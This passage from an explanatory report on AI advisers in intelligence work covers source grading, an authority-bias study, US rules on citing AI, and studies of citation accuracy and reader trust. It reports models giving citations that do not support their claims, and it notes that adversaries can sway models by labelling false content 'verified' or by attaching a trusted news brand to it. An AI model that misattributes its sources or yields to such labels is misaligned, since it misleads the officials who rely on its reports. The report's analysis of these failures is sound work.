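Odds of 77 to 1 are a probability of about 98.7 percent. But if the driver is wrong, all three reports are wrong, so the second and third add nothing and the probability is still at most 81 percent. The official believes the chance of error is about 1 percent when it is at least 19 percent. Even for independent reports, multiplying the odds would overstate the probability, because a grade of 2 already takes earlier reports into account.

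The mistake is in how the reader combines the reports, so better grades for each report would not solve it. The service has to trace the reports to the driver and grade the driver's claim once. Shared origins also complicate tests that withhold one source at a time, since two copies of the claim would remain. Curveball was an easier case in one respect, because the agency that issued the reports knew they all came from him.

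An AI adviser might help with part of this work. Software can compare the wording, dates and details of thousands of reports and flag those that share an odd phrase or the same mistake. But if nobody wrote down where the journalist, the cousin and the businessman heard the story, the text may contain no sign that the driver was their source.

### How models respond to claims of authority

An AI adviser that reads such a file will see labels such as "confirmed" and "completely reliable," which it should take into account but not treat as proof. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested how easily such a label leads a model away from a correct answer. They asked eight models free-response trivia questions, first without a source and then with the note "According to the verified source, the answer is," followed by a wrong answer.

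Kumar and Chopra count a response as deference only if the model answered correctly without the source and then switched to the source's wrong answer.

| Model | Correct answers that switched to the source's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 87.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 82.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 65.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% |

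Gemini shows that such deference is not inevitable. Kumar and Chopra consider it a real exception because the same prompts affected every other model, although their software could not interpret nearly a quarter of Gemini's responses. Newer models may already rank differently.

Kumar and Chopra also tested the five models with openly available parameters on different wordings of the note, keeping the question and the wrong answer the same. A hedged suggestion caused the fewest switches and the "verified source" caused the most. Careful readers also give less weight to a hedged claim, so this is reasonable, but anyone can type the word "verified." An A1 grade in an intelligence file comes from a person the service can question, while one on a web page may come from someone who wants to deceive the reader. An adversary can easily influence an adviser that treats the two alike.

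The models were much more skeptical of their users. When the wrong answer came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert, the share of wrong answers rose by 0.8 percentage points for Grok and fell by 3.1 points for GPT-5.4. When it came from the verified source, the share rose by 79.6 points for Grok and 34.5 points for GPT-5.4 on the same questions. An official who argues with an AI adviser and fails to change its answer therefore learns little about how it would treat a false document. The difference between the effects of the user and the verified source was smaller in some other models, including Qwen.

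Some of this deference may be sensible. A person who is fairly sure of an answer might change it after hearing that a verified source disagrees, and the models had no way to check. Models can also answer trivia from built-in knowledge more easily than questions about the state of a foreign army's depots. Kumar and Chopra recommend that the next step be to measure both how often a model follows correct sources and how often it rejects wrong ones, which would be a better test of judgment.

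They attempted a fix by comparing a model's internal activity with and without a source's endorsement and then, while the model was answering, removing the part that differed. In Qwen, this reduced the share of wrong answers under a false source from 42.7 to 5.2 percent. In GPT-OSS the share fell from 59.9 to 44.0 percent, and in Gemma it barely changed. They did not test whether the altered models still learned from correct sources, which matters because an adviser that ignored its sources would pass the deference test but be useless.

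In most related experiments, higher claimed authority had a greater effect. Kumar and Chopra cite Mammen and colleagues (2026), who found that misleading endorsements became more persuasive as the endorser's stated expertise increased, and Joswin and colleagues (2026), who found that accuracy on medical questions fell more when the wrong advice came from a more senior professional. However, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that stated expertise alone had little effect. How a prompt presents the expert may matter as much as the expert's rank.

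Other researchers have asked models to grade sources directly. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared news outlet ratings by three models, now old, with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two media-rating organizations. The models first rated each outlet reliable or unreliable from built-in knowledge alone, without a definition of reliability. They also gave each outlet a political label and listed keywords to justify the rating. Later in the study, the models could retrieve outside information and revise their assessments.

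Models may also apply such ratings when nobody asks for them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied models that process both images and text, and concluded that they have built-in expectations about the credibility of news brands, which affect how they treat a story. The paper warns that someone could exploit this to make false content seem credible by attaching a trusted brand to it, or to suppress true content by linking it to a distrusted one. It covers only eight outlets, mostly English-language, and compares the models' judgments with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which are themselves disputed. Agreement with those ratings shows that a model has absorbed one professional opinion of an outlet, not that it knows whether a particular story is true.

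### What a machine-issued grade could mean

Newspapers are relatively easy for an AI adviser to grade, because its training data includes a lot of writing about them. A human source whom the service knows by a codename should not appear in any training data, so the adviser has to grade that person using only the file.

An AI adviser could grade a source partly on its track record. The Army manual in Samet's study based reliability mainly on how often a source's reports had turned out to be true, and software can count that if someone has recorded the outcomes. Suppose the logistics officer has sent 20 reports, the service has been able to check 12, and 10 of those were right. An adviser that gave those figures would tell the official more than a grade of B does. It should add that, with only 12 reports checked, the officer's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 95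 percent. The reports that a service can check may also be the least important ones. A source under enemy control might send accurate but trivial reports for months to build up a good record before sending a false report on something important.

An AI adviser could base a report's credibility number on a comparison with everything else in the file, which no human grader has time to make. The number would still have the scale's existing problems with surprising or repeated reports. The model's built-in knowledge may also affect the comparison, which could create a new problem. If the army reorganized its supply system after the model's training ended, the adviser might grade an accurate report on the new system as "improbable."

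Access and motive are harder for an AI adviser to grade. A case officer who has met the source may have noticed that they were frightened or seemed to repeat a prepared story, but the adviser has only what the officer wrote down. It could still point out that the source claims to see weekly fuel returns but has reported things that would not appear in them. It could not establish whether the source has the job they claim, or who else is paying them. An analyst at headquarters is in much the same position, which is one reason US rules require analysts to take the source descriptor from the original report.

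An AI adviser could follow the same rule by passing on the collector's grade, naming who gave it, and listing any inconsistencies separately. If the collector gave no grade and the service has checked none of the source's reports, the accurate letter is F. A model trained on past ratings might well give B2 instead. In the 1968 exercise, a program that put B2 on every report would have matched the human graders 74 percent of the time, so high agreement with human graders would be weak evidence that a machine can grade sources.

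## What do current rules say about AI in intelligence reports?

US intelligence analysts who use an AI tool on public or commercial information must cite the tool, much as they would cite a newspaper. Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, which ODNI issued on December 2, 2024, sets this requirement. It applies ICD 206, the general sourcing directive, to publicly available information, commercially available information, and open-source intelligence, which analysts derive entirely from such material.

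The new standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public, Federal News Network reported. The 2017 version did not mention AI, according to Pangea Research. The new standard is unclassified, and ODNI (2025) lists it in a public database, so companies can design their tools around it and allied services can train with it. Jason Barrett, the agencies' open-source executive, called it the first of several necessary updates to their guidance, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

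### How an analyst cites an AI tool

According to MeriTalk, the standard applies to reports that draw on all kinds of intelligence as well as to standalone open-source products. It covers classification models, which sort items into categories, and generative systems, which write text or produce images. A checklist for analysts in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists the elements of an AI citation as the tool's name, version, relevant settings, training data origin, and performance measures, in addition to the usual details such as the date and classification. For a generative system, the standard's example also includes the prompt. As Pangea Research explains, the same model can give meaningfully different results with a different prompt or different settings.

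Suppose an analyst has a language model summarize 64 local news articles about fuel deliveries near the border. An endnote with all these elements might read:

> (Unclassified) DraftXYZ, version 3.1, Company Z. "Fuel deliveries in the border province," generated January 10, 2026. Prompt: "Summarize the 64 attached articles and assess whether deliveries have risen since December 1. Cite the articles you use." Settings: web search off, randomness at minimum. Source descriptor: DraftXYZ is a general-purpose language model trained mostly on public web text up to June 2025. In our tests on similar material, 6 percent of its statements had no basis in the article it cited. It often confuses local place names. The articles are from 11 local newspapers and came through a commercial news service that translated them by machine.

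The last sentence follows a separate rule for information whose provider is not its original source. The citation should identify who created or owns the data, where it is stored, and any changes made to it.

The performance figures suit some tools better than others. Zubic's examples are precision and recall. For a program that looks for tanker trucks in satellite images, precision is the share of flagged objects that are tanker trucks, and recall is the share of the real trucks that the program finds. If precision is 90 percent and the program flags 50 objects, the official can expect about five of them to be something else. A judgment about whether an army will attack is much harder to score, because the agency would need many similar judgments with known outcomes.

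The standard also repeats ICD 206's one-year rule for keeping sources that may change. A saved copy of the model's answer would presumably satisfy this rule, but a reader who wants to run the model again needs the same version, which the company may have retired by then.

### What the citation leaves out

The official can learn a lot about DraftXYZ from the endnote, but not which of the 64 articles its answer depended on. The endnote would be the same even if only one article reported a large fuel convoy and the other 63 were about gasoline prices.

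This gap exists because the standard treats an AI tool as a source that an analyst cites. According to Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post for the data company Babel Street, the standard defines a source as "an originator or discrete parcel of data or ..." Pangea Research compares an AI tool to a human source, with training data in place of the source's access, an accuracy rate in place of reliability, and known failures in place of other limitations. The comparison helps, but training data is a poor substitute for access. An analyst can explain in a descriptor that the logistics officer sees the depots' weekly returns, but describing training data as "public web text up to June 2025" does not show where a model got a particular piece of information.

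The standard's example of a generative AI citation has the same gap. As Mason reproduces it, an analyst asks a fictional platform called TalkXYZ for a formal report on the history of Beijing and adds, "Include citations from National Geographic." The endnote records this request but doesn't show whether the platform supplied real citations or whether its account depended on them. Mason, Zubic and Pangea Research describe no duty to make the system cite its own sources or identify which ones its answer depended on.

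The rule on providers arguably covers this already, but following it would not show the official which articles mattered. If an AI tool counts as a provider that repackages other people's information, the analyst has to trace its answer back to the original articles. Pangea Research interprets the rule in roughly this way for commercial background checks, where the citation should name the underlying databases as far as the analyst knows them. Here, that would give the official only a list of 64 articles and their provenance.

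ICD 206 still applies to the finished report. If the analyst's judgment depends on the convoy article, the analyst must cite it, and should cite the article itself because the directive prefers the most original source. A careful analyst would therefore find the article and read it before citing it. To do that without reading all 64 articles, which the tool was meant to make unnecessary, the analyst has to know which one to look for.

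The standard also seems to assume that an analyst handles the tool's output before it reaches the reader. When an AI adviser drafts the whole report, possibly no analyst has decided what to cite. The standard is about public and commercial information, so it may not cover an adviser that reads only classified cables.

### The general directive on AI

ICD 505 is broader, covering AI that the intelligence agencies develop, buy or use, whatever kind of information it handles. ODNI signed it on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. The amended version, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drops the original's role for the agencies' diversity chief but keeps the provisions relevant to sourcing.

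| Subject | Requirement | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Agencies must inform recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive | Unless operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it |
| Traceability | Agencies must maintain "data traceability" across AI inputs and outputs | "To the maximum extent practicable" |
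| Analytic standards | Agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206 | "When relevant" |
| Audits | Agencies must make their AI auditable for performance and compliance, and audit it periodically | Each agency audits its own AI |
| Responsibility | Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject its findings | The right to challenge and reject applies "when appropriate" |

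Such a label, like the geospatial agency's template, would not show the official what the report is based on. It is also hard to say when AI has "substantially influenced" something. If an AI adviser selects five of forty cables and an analyst writes a report from them, the adviser may have largely determined the conclusion without writing any of the report.

The traceability rule is more promising, but the directive does not define traceability. On a weak reading, an agency complies if it logs which documents went into the system and which answer came out. The log for the fuel summary would list 64 articles and one summary. On a stronger reading, the agency would have to connect each statement to the inputs that produced it. Because the rule requires only as much traceability as is practicable, the duty could become stricter as methods for tracing an answer to its inputs improve.

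The rule on analytic standards is probably the best basis in current policy for requiring AI advisers to identify decisive sources. An AI adviser that drafts a judgment without indicating what it depends on does not really enable analysts to write the endnotes that ICD 206 requires. However, the sentence after the rule says agencies should meet the requirement by giving the AI data, and giving staff the AI's outputs, in line with an existing policy on sharing information. This guidance seems to be more about whether analysts can obtain the material than about which parts of it shaped the answer.

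ICD 505 also requires agencies to track "AI provenance," meaning the history of the AI system itself. Each agency must document its models and enter them in a central registry. An entry might help someone find out which version of a model generated a report in March, but it would not identify the cables used as input.

The directive's rules on classification could give agencies a practical reason to care about dependence. If an AI system could reveal classified data it has seen, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of that data. A summary of newspaper articles might be marked top secret because the system had once handled top secret cables. Staff can apply a different marking if classification guidance supports it, and evidence that the summary depended only on the newspapers might help them justify the change.

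The directive applies only its risk management rules to a free public chatbot that an agency has not modified and that staff use on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who used one for a report on public information would still have to cite it under ICS 206-01.

### Guidance on foundation models and the law on audits

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) covers foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. They include the language models behind AI advisers. The guidance deals mainly with the privacy of Americans, but one of its rules depends on where an answer came from. If a prompt returns information that the agency does not already hold, and someone copies, saves, supplements or uses it, the guidance presumes that the agency has collected new information, and legal limits on collection apply.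 Information that the agency had already collected normally does not count as new.

To apply this rule, staff need to know whether the model's answer came from the agency's files or from built-in knowledge. As in the runway case, a citation to a file does not settle that. The guidance relies on what staff would "reasonably" understand the information to be. It also calls for agencies to explore ways of marking information about Americans so that others can trace it to the model and the activity that generated it, though they may not be able to trace it any further.

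Congress also required the Director of National Intelligence to set policies on AI by December 22, 2024, under section 3334m of title 50 of the U.S. Code (reproduced on congress.wiki). The policies must specify how auditors should examine models, "as necessary," and what documentation auditors should receive. They must also set minimum documentation for systems bought from outside companies and for synthetic data used in training. The director must review the policies every year and, as far as possible, apply them to public models that agencies run on classified networks.

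The section does not mention citations or the sources behind an analytic judgment. The "dependencies" it requires agencies to track are other systems that could be affected when an agency retrains or retires a model. It also calls for testing standards for common uses, with a non-exhaustive list of examples that includes machine translation, object detection and object recognition but not drafting a key judgment. The law leaves the content of audits largely to the director, so the director could probably add checks on sourcing without going back to Congress.

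### Which of these rules still apply?

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) "and associated guidance," but does not list that guidance. The memorandum is mostly about adopting AI faster, avoiding dependence on single vendors, and preventing companies from disabling systems that the military relies on. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but does not mention how they should cite sources.

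ICD 505 is probably still in force, although some parts no longer work. Its impact assessments and much of its risk management rely on NSM-25, which has been rescinded. Its provisions on labels, traceability, audits and analytic standards do not mention NSM-25, and the directive is also based on legislation and an older executive order. Under the new memorandum, agencies must update their policies after further guidance arrives, which suggests that existing policies stay in place until then. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes both ICD 505 and ICS 206-01, but ODNI no longer updates it.

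ICS 206-01 implements ICD 206, which long predates NSM-25, so the end of NSM-25 should not affect it much. Section 3334m is a statute, which a president cannot repeal by memorandum. The interim guidance on foundation models is the most vulnerable, because its schedule of six-month reviews starts from the issue of NSM-25 and it could well count as "associated guidance." AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, labels the guidance as proposed, although the text describes government lawyers as "providing" it. The older privacy rules it interprets apply whether or not the guidance is in force.

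The memorandum gave the responsible officials 90 days, until early September 2026, to replace the policy on governing AI in national security systems, but it is unclear whether they met that deadline. The memorandum also gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. Those methods could include a check on sourcing, but the memorandum does not call for one.

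In March 2026, ODNI was already working on its own framework, which would include standards to speed the use of AI for cybersecurity and other tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). The article does not mention sourcing or analysis. ODNI does not appear to have published the framework, and the June memorandum may have superseded it. Tulsi Gabbard was director in March, but by October Jay Clayton held the post and had also taken on the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

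Some of the rules are secret. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, and its test methods are to be published only "where appropriate." ICD 505 leaves many procedures to individual agencies and opens the model registry to the intelligence community but not to the public. An agency could already have an internal rule, unseen by outsiders, that requires its AI advisers to identify decisive sources.

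### Standards for law enforcement and allied analysts

Outside the US intelligence agencies, IALEIA added AI to its standards for law enforcement and other analysts in May 2026, with contributors from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. The standards accept AI as a legitimate tool for tasks such as sorting large datasets and finding links between people. They call for human oversight, a record of the model's limitations, and attention to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They also say that AI-assisted work "requires data provenance, reproducibility, and auditability."

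The IALEIA standards are more direct than ICD 505 but have less force, because IALEIA strongly encourages analysts to follow them but cannot compel them to. The glossary defines data provenance as metadata that tracks where data came from and how it changed. It does not define reproducibility or auditability, so a police department could reasonably claim to comply if it kept its prompts and files.

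The 2025 principles for Canada's government analysts, which IALEIA quotes, similarly require analysts to explain and support their analysis and the process behind it. The principles as quoted do not mention AI, but an analyst who could not explain why an AI adviser reached its conclusion would have trouble meeting this requirement.

Reproducibility comes closest of IALEIA's three requirements to testing what a judgment depends on, because it implies that someone can run the system again. But a model could give the same answer each time it was given the same 64 articles without using them, by answering from built-in knowledge. To find out whether the convoy article was decisive, someone would have to run the model again without it, which none of these public rules requires.

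## Do the sources that AI advisers cite support what they say, and do readers check?

If an AI adviser cites the convoy article as its source for a rise in fuel deliveries, the analyst can open the article and see whether it reports one. This checks whether the article supports the claim, not whether the adviser relied on it, but readers can do it themselves, and researchers have done it for thousands of citations.

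### How researchers measure support

The usual definition of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021; final version 2023). In effect, a passage supports a claim if someone could truthfully write "according to this passage" in front of it. The paper first defines support for claims that make sense on their own, then extends the definition to claims that need context, such as "it cannot move before spring", which nobody can check without knowing what "it" is.

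Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this definition into two scores that software can calculate. Each sentence of an answer counts as a claim. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that are fully supported by their cited passages taken together. A claim without a citation counts as unsupported. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that belong to a fully supported claim and either support it alone or are needed to complete the support.

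Suppose an AI adviser writes four sentences for the official who is worried about the neighboring army.

| Claim | Cited sources | Fully supported? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The border depots held fuel for about three days of fighting on January 4. | The logistics officer's report | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| No fuel trains stood at the two largest depots on January 9. | A satellite imagery report and an article on gasoline prices | Yes | 1 of 2 |
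| The army canceled its winter exercise and sent a brigade back to barracks. | A cable on the exercise and a cable on the brigade | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The army is unlikely to attack before the end of March. | The logistics officer's report | No | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall = 3/4 = 75 percent

Citation precision = 4/6 ≈ 67 percent

The gasoline article does not help because it does not mention trains, and the satellite report is enough without it. Each cable supports a different half of the third claim, so both are needed. The fourth claim is unsupported because the officer reported only on fuel.

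But the fourth claim is the judgment the official asked for. Judgments go beyond their sources, so a strict test will fail many reasonable ones, while an adviser could score 100 percent by only repeating reports. Gao and colleagues got almost perfect citation scores by using the top search result as the answer and citing it, which is one reason they also score fluency and correctness. In intelligence reports, the two citation scores are therefore more useful for checking the underlying information than the key judgments. To check a judgment, a reviewer has to assess how strongly the cited reports favor it, which is harder to automate.

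To calculate precision, evaluators remove sources from the list of citations but do not run the model again, so the score does not show whether the model's answer would have changed without those sources.

The scores also depend on who or what decides whether a passage supports a claim. Gao and colleagues used a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and found that its scores correlated strongly with human judgments. However, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that such checkers disagree with each other, so the reported share of unsupported citations depends on which one a study uses. The paper recommends using human judgments as the standard and warns against comparing studies by a single number.

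In 2023, about half of the answers that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave to everyday "how" and "why" questions were not fully supported by the sources they cited. On a set of factual questions, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6 percent when it saw the passages before answering. When it answered from built-in knowledge and software then looked for matching passages, recall fell to 26.7 percent, although the answers were almost as accurate. Adding citations afterwards therefore often produced visibly poor ones at that time, but better search tools may have changed this.

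### Invented references

Early chatbots often cited works that did not exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) traces research on the problem to Walters and Wilder, who asked two models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated.

Systems that search the web invent fewer references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, had never saved a copy. By this definition, between 3.0 and 13.3 percent of links were invented, depending on the system. Gemini 2.5 Pro's Deep Research mode, which gave about 113 links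 per question, had the highest rate, while OpenAI's research agent had a rate of 3.5 percent. Some of the pages counted as invented may have existed without the archive saving them.

Rao and colleagues also gave three models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a short program for checking links, and had them answer 435 questions written by experts. Each model's share of dead links fell to less than 1 percent, from between 4.9 and 16.0 percent without the program. A smaller model did worse because it kept proposing links that the program had flagged. An intelligence agency should find such checks easier, because it can look up every document number in its own database.

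That would still leave many bad citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations from AI agents working on unsolved biomedical questions and found that only 0.7 percent were invented, but 15.9 percent of the real citations were to papers that did not support the claim. One model, GLM-5.1, also invented about 15 percent of its citations, mostly clinical trial registration numbers that it produced from built-in knowledge.

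### Real pages that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found more unsupported claims on general research questions. They gave 14 models a search tool and 130 questions, then retrieved the pages that the models had cited. Software tested whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. These are the results for six of the stronger models:

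| Model | Links that work | Pages on topic | Claims that the page supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will therefore usually be reassured, even though the page often lacks the fact it is cited for. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.5. All six models tested now have successors, which may do better.

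Citations also supported a smaller share of the models' claims when the models did more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. This is a concern for intelligence work because an agency would most want an AI adviser for questions that require a lot of reading.

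Some of the failures may come from the method. When a citation stood at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every preceding sentence that had no citation, though it may not have been meant to cover them all. The researchers also checked only 50 to 100 of the automated judgments by hand. An unsupported claim can still be true, for example if the fact is on another page that the model read but did not cite.

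Onweller and colleagues' results are much worse than those of *OpenBioRQ*, but the two studies measured different things. *OpenBioRQ* looked for citations to the wrong paper, whereas Onweller and colleagues checked each claim's numbers, dates and other details against the cited page. Given both sets of results, readers can reasonably expect a long AI-written report to contain several citations that do not support its claims.

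### What journalists found in AI answers about the news

In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters, mostly in Europe, checked AI answers by hand in 14 languages for a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). They rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of them (BBC/EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). The rate was 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for ChatGPT, and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity.

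Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers. It also often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to it. In one case it described its answer as drawing on NPR, the US public radio network, but none of the 11 sources it listed were from NPR. The questions may have encouraged this, because they asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's material where possible.

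Some of the journalists may have been strict, because they were judging how AI companies had treated their own employers' work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian news organizations suing OpenAI. The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent between the first and second rounds of research.

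The journalists also noticed problems that an automated check for support would miss, such as citing a secondhand source instead of the original. Of the 108 sources Radio-Canada counted in ChatGPT's answers, 58 percent were from Wikipedia. In an answer about Elon Musk, Gemini relied on a Wikipedia page that attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled *Le Monde* article. The Wikipedia page supports the claim, so the citation would pass an automated check. But an analyst following ICD 206 would have to find the *Le Monde* article, and might discover that several other citations also go back to it.

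AI assistants also chose one-sided sources. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. The pages left out the two constitutional changes that had helped Putin stay in office. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech website that the Czech army's secret service had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. An analyst who treated a lack of reporting as a denial would make a serious mistake.

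BBC/EBU found that 14 percent of answers had significant problems with context, meaning that they left out information or perspectives a reader needed. This is the closest figure to a measure of one-sided source selection, which BBC/EBU do not report. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes later tests in which chatbots got the facts right but failed on context and judgment.

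Opening the cited source therefore reveals some errors but not others:

| Error | What a reader finds on opening the source | What else would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Nothing | A program that checks links or document numbers |
| Source does not support the claim | No evidence for the claim | A second reader or an automated check |
| Secondary copy | The claim, sometimes with a reference to the original | Tracing the claim to its origin |
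| One-sided selection | The claim | A search for sources that disagree |
| The answer did not depend on the source | The claim | Running the system again without the source |

### Do wrong citations still raise trust?

Readers trust an answer more when it has citations, even irrelevant ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT questions of their own choosing and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some participants' citations were web addresses taken at random from other people's questions. These random citations still raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one.

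The researchers found the relevant citations in this experiment by searching Google for each finished answer and attaching the top results. As in the runway case, the citations agreed with an answer that did not depend on them, and readers trusted it more anyway.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read AI-written search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated how accurate, complete and trustworthy the results were. Adding references and links raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones did. Ding and colleagues found that random citations did less well, perhaps because anyone who looked at a random address could see that it was unrelated to the question, while an invented link can look quite plausible.

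Li and Aral also tested colored highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in each part of its answer. The highlighting lowered trust whether it marked high or low confidence. If officials react the same way, an AI adviser that describes its sources' weaknesses may seem less trustworthy than one that only adds footnotes. An agency that chose its AI tools by user satisfaction could then choose one that doesn't describe those weaknesses.

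### How often do readers open the sources?

Most people rarely check the sources that AI cites. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary, people clicked on one of its sources in only about 1 percent of visits. The researchers counted only clicks on the first three sources in each summary, so they probably missed some. Many of these people were presumably looking up something unimportant and had little reason to check.

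Other studies found higher rates, although they measured different things:

- In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations for 9.8 percent of the answers that had any. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address, not necessarily opening the page.
- Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Students interacted most with ChatGPT's references, but even there the click rate was only about 12 percent. They were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway.
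- According to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.
- *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users clicked a link in at least 15 percent of the reports from a tool for finding scientific papers.

Some professional readers also fail to check sources carefully. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they do not thoroughly check references, and 24 said they had never suspected a reference was fake. Of 75 researchers who used AI, 13 said they cite papers it suggests without reading them.

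Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked citations tended to trust the answers less. The experiment does not show which came first, but the researchers think doubtful people are more likely to check. If so, readers mostly check answers that already look wrong and are likely to miss plausible mistakes.

### What helps readers catch errors?

Showing readers the relevant passage seems to help. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, had people judge whether AI-generated answers about three science articles were correct. The researchers had planted errors in about 30 percent of the answers. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

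People given the three paragraphs were about as accurate as those given the full article, and faster. People given the explanation were also faster, but accepted more wrong answers. The prompt had asked the model to justify each answer, so explanations might do less harm if the model were told to look for mistakes instead. Still, an agency should be careful about letting an AI adviser explain why its own citations are good.

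The search program chose the three paragraphs by their similarity to the answer, so it could easily miss a paragraph that contradicted the answer in different words. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full source may work better for complex questions. In an intelligence report, an agency could show the cited passage beside each claim and let the reader open the whole document with one click.

Reducing the effort involved may also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favorably. Such habits may be hard to change through layout alone. *Seeing to Think* (2026) compared ways of displaying sources to 372 people writing essays with an AI system. The display affected how they read, but their essays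 averaged between five and six citations whichever display they had.

### Do intelligence analysts check?

No public study appears to measure how often intelligence analysts or officials open the sources that an AI adviser cites. They have more reason to check than someone searching for a recipe, and they are trained to question sources, but they also work under deadlines that may leave them little time to do so.

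The nearest evidence comes from cybersecurity. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, describes experienced threat analysts who said the main barriers to using language models were invented information and the difficulty of verifying answers. Most of these analysts had little experience with the models. The review also mentions a test in which professional threat hunters judged deceptive content to be genuine, though only ten people took part. The analysts who named the barriers were clearly aware of the problem, but that does not show that they would check every citation or catch every error.

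In June 2026, an article in the CIA's journal warned that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. An analyst with a heavy workload, it said, may accept AI-written text uncritically. The article did not measure how often this happens, but the experiments on the public make the warning plausible. It recommended, among other things, marking which parts of a product came from AI and describing the prompts.

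Even a conscientious official can check only a few citations. Suppose 8 of a brief's 40 citations do not support their claims, and the official has time to open 4. If the official picks at random, they will find fewer than one of the 8 on average. They would do better to open the sources that the main judgment depends on, if the brief identified them.

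## How can withholding a source show what a judgment depends on?

To test whether a judgment depends on a source, an agency can withhold that source, run the AI adviser again on the same question, and check whether the judgment changes.

### The source removal test

Suppose an AI adviser has read 16 sources and judged that the neighboring army is unlikely to attack before the end of March. To find out whether this depends on the logistics officer's report about fuel, the agency would take five steps:

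1. Fix the question, the sources, the instructions, the model version and its settings, and decide what counts as the same judgment.
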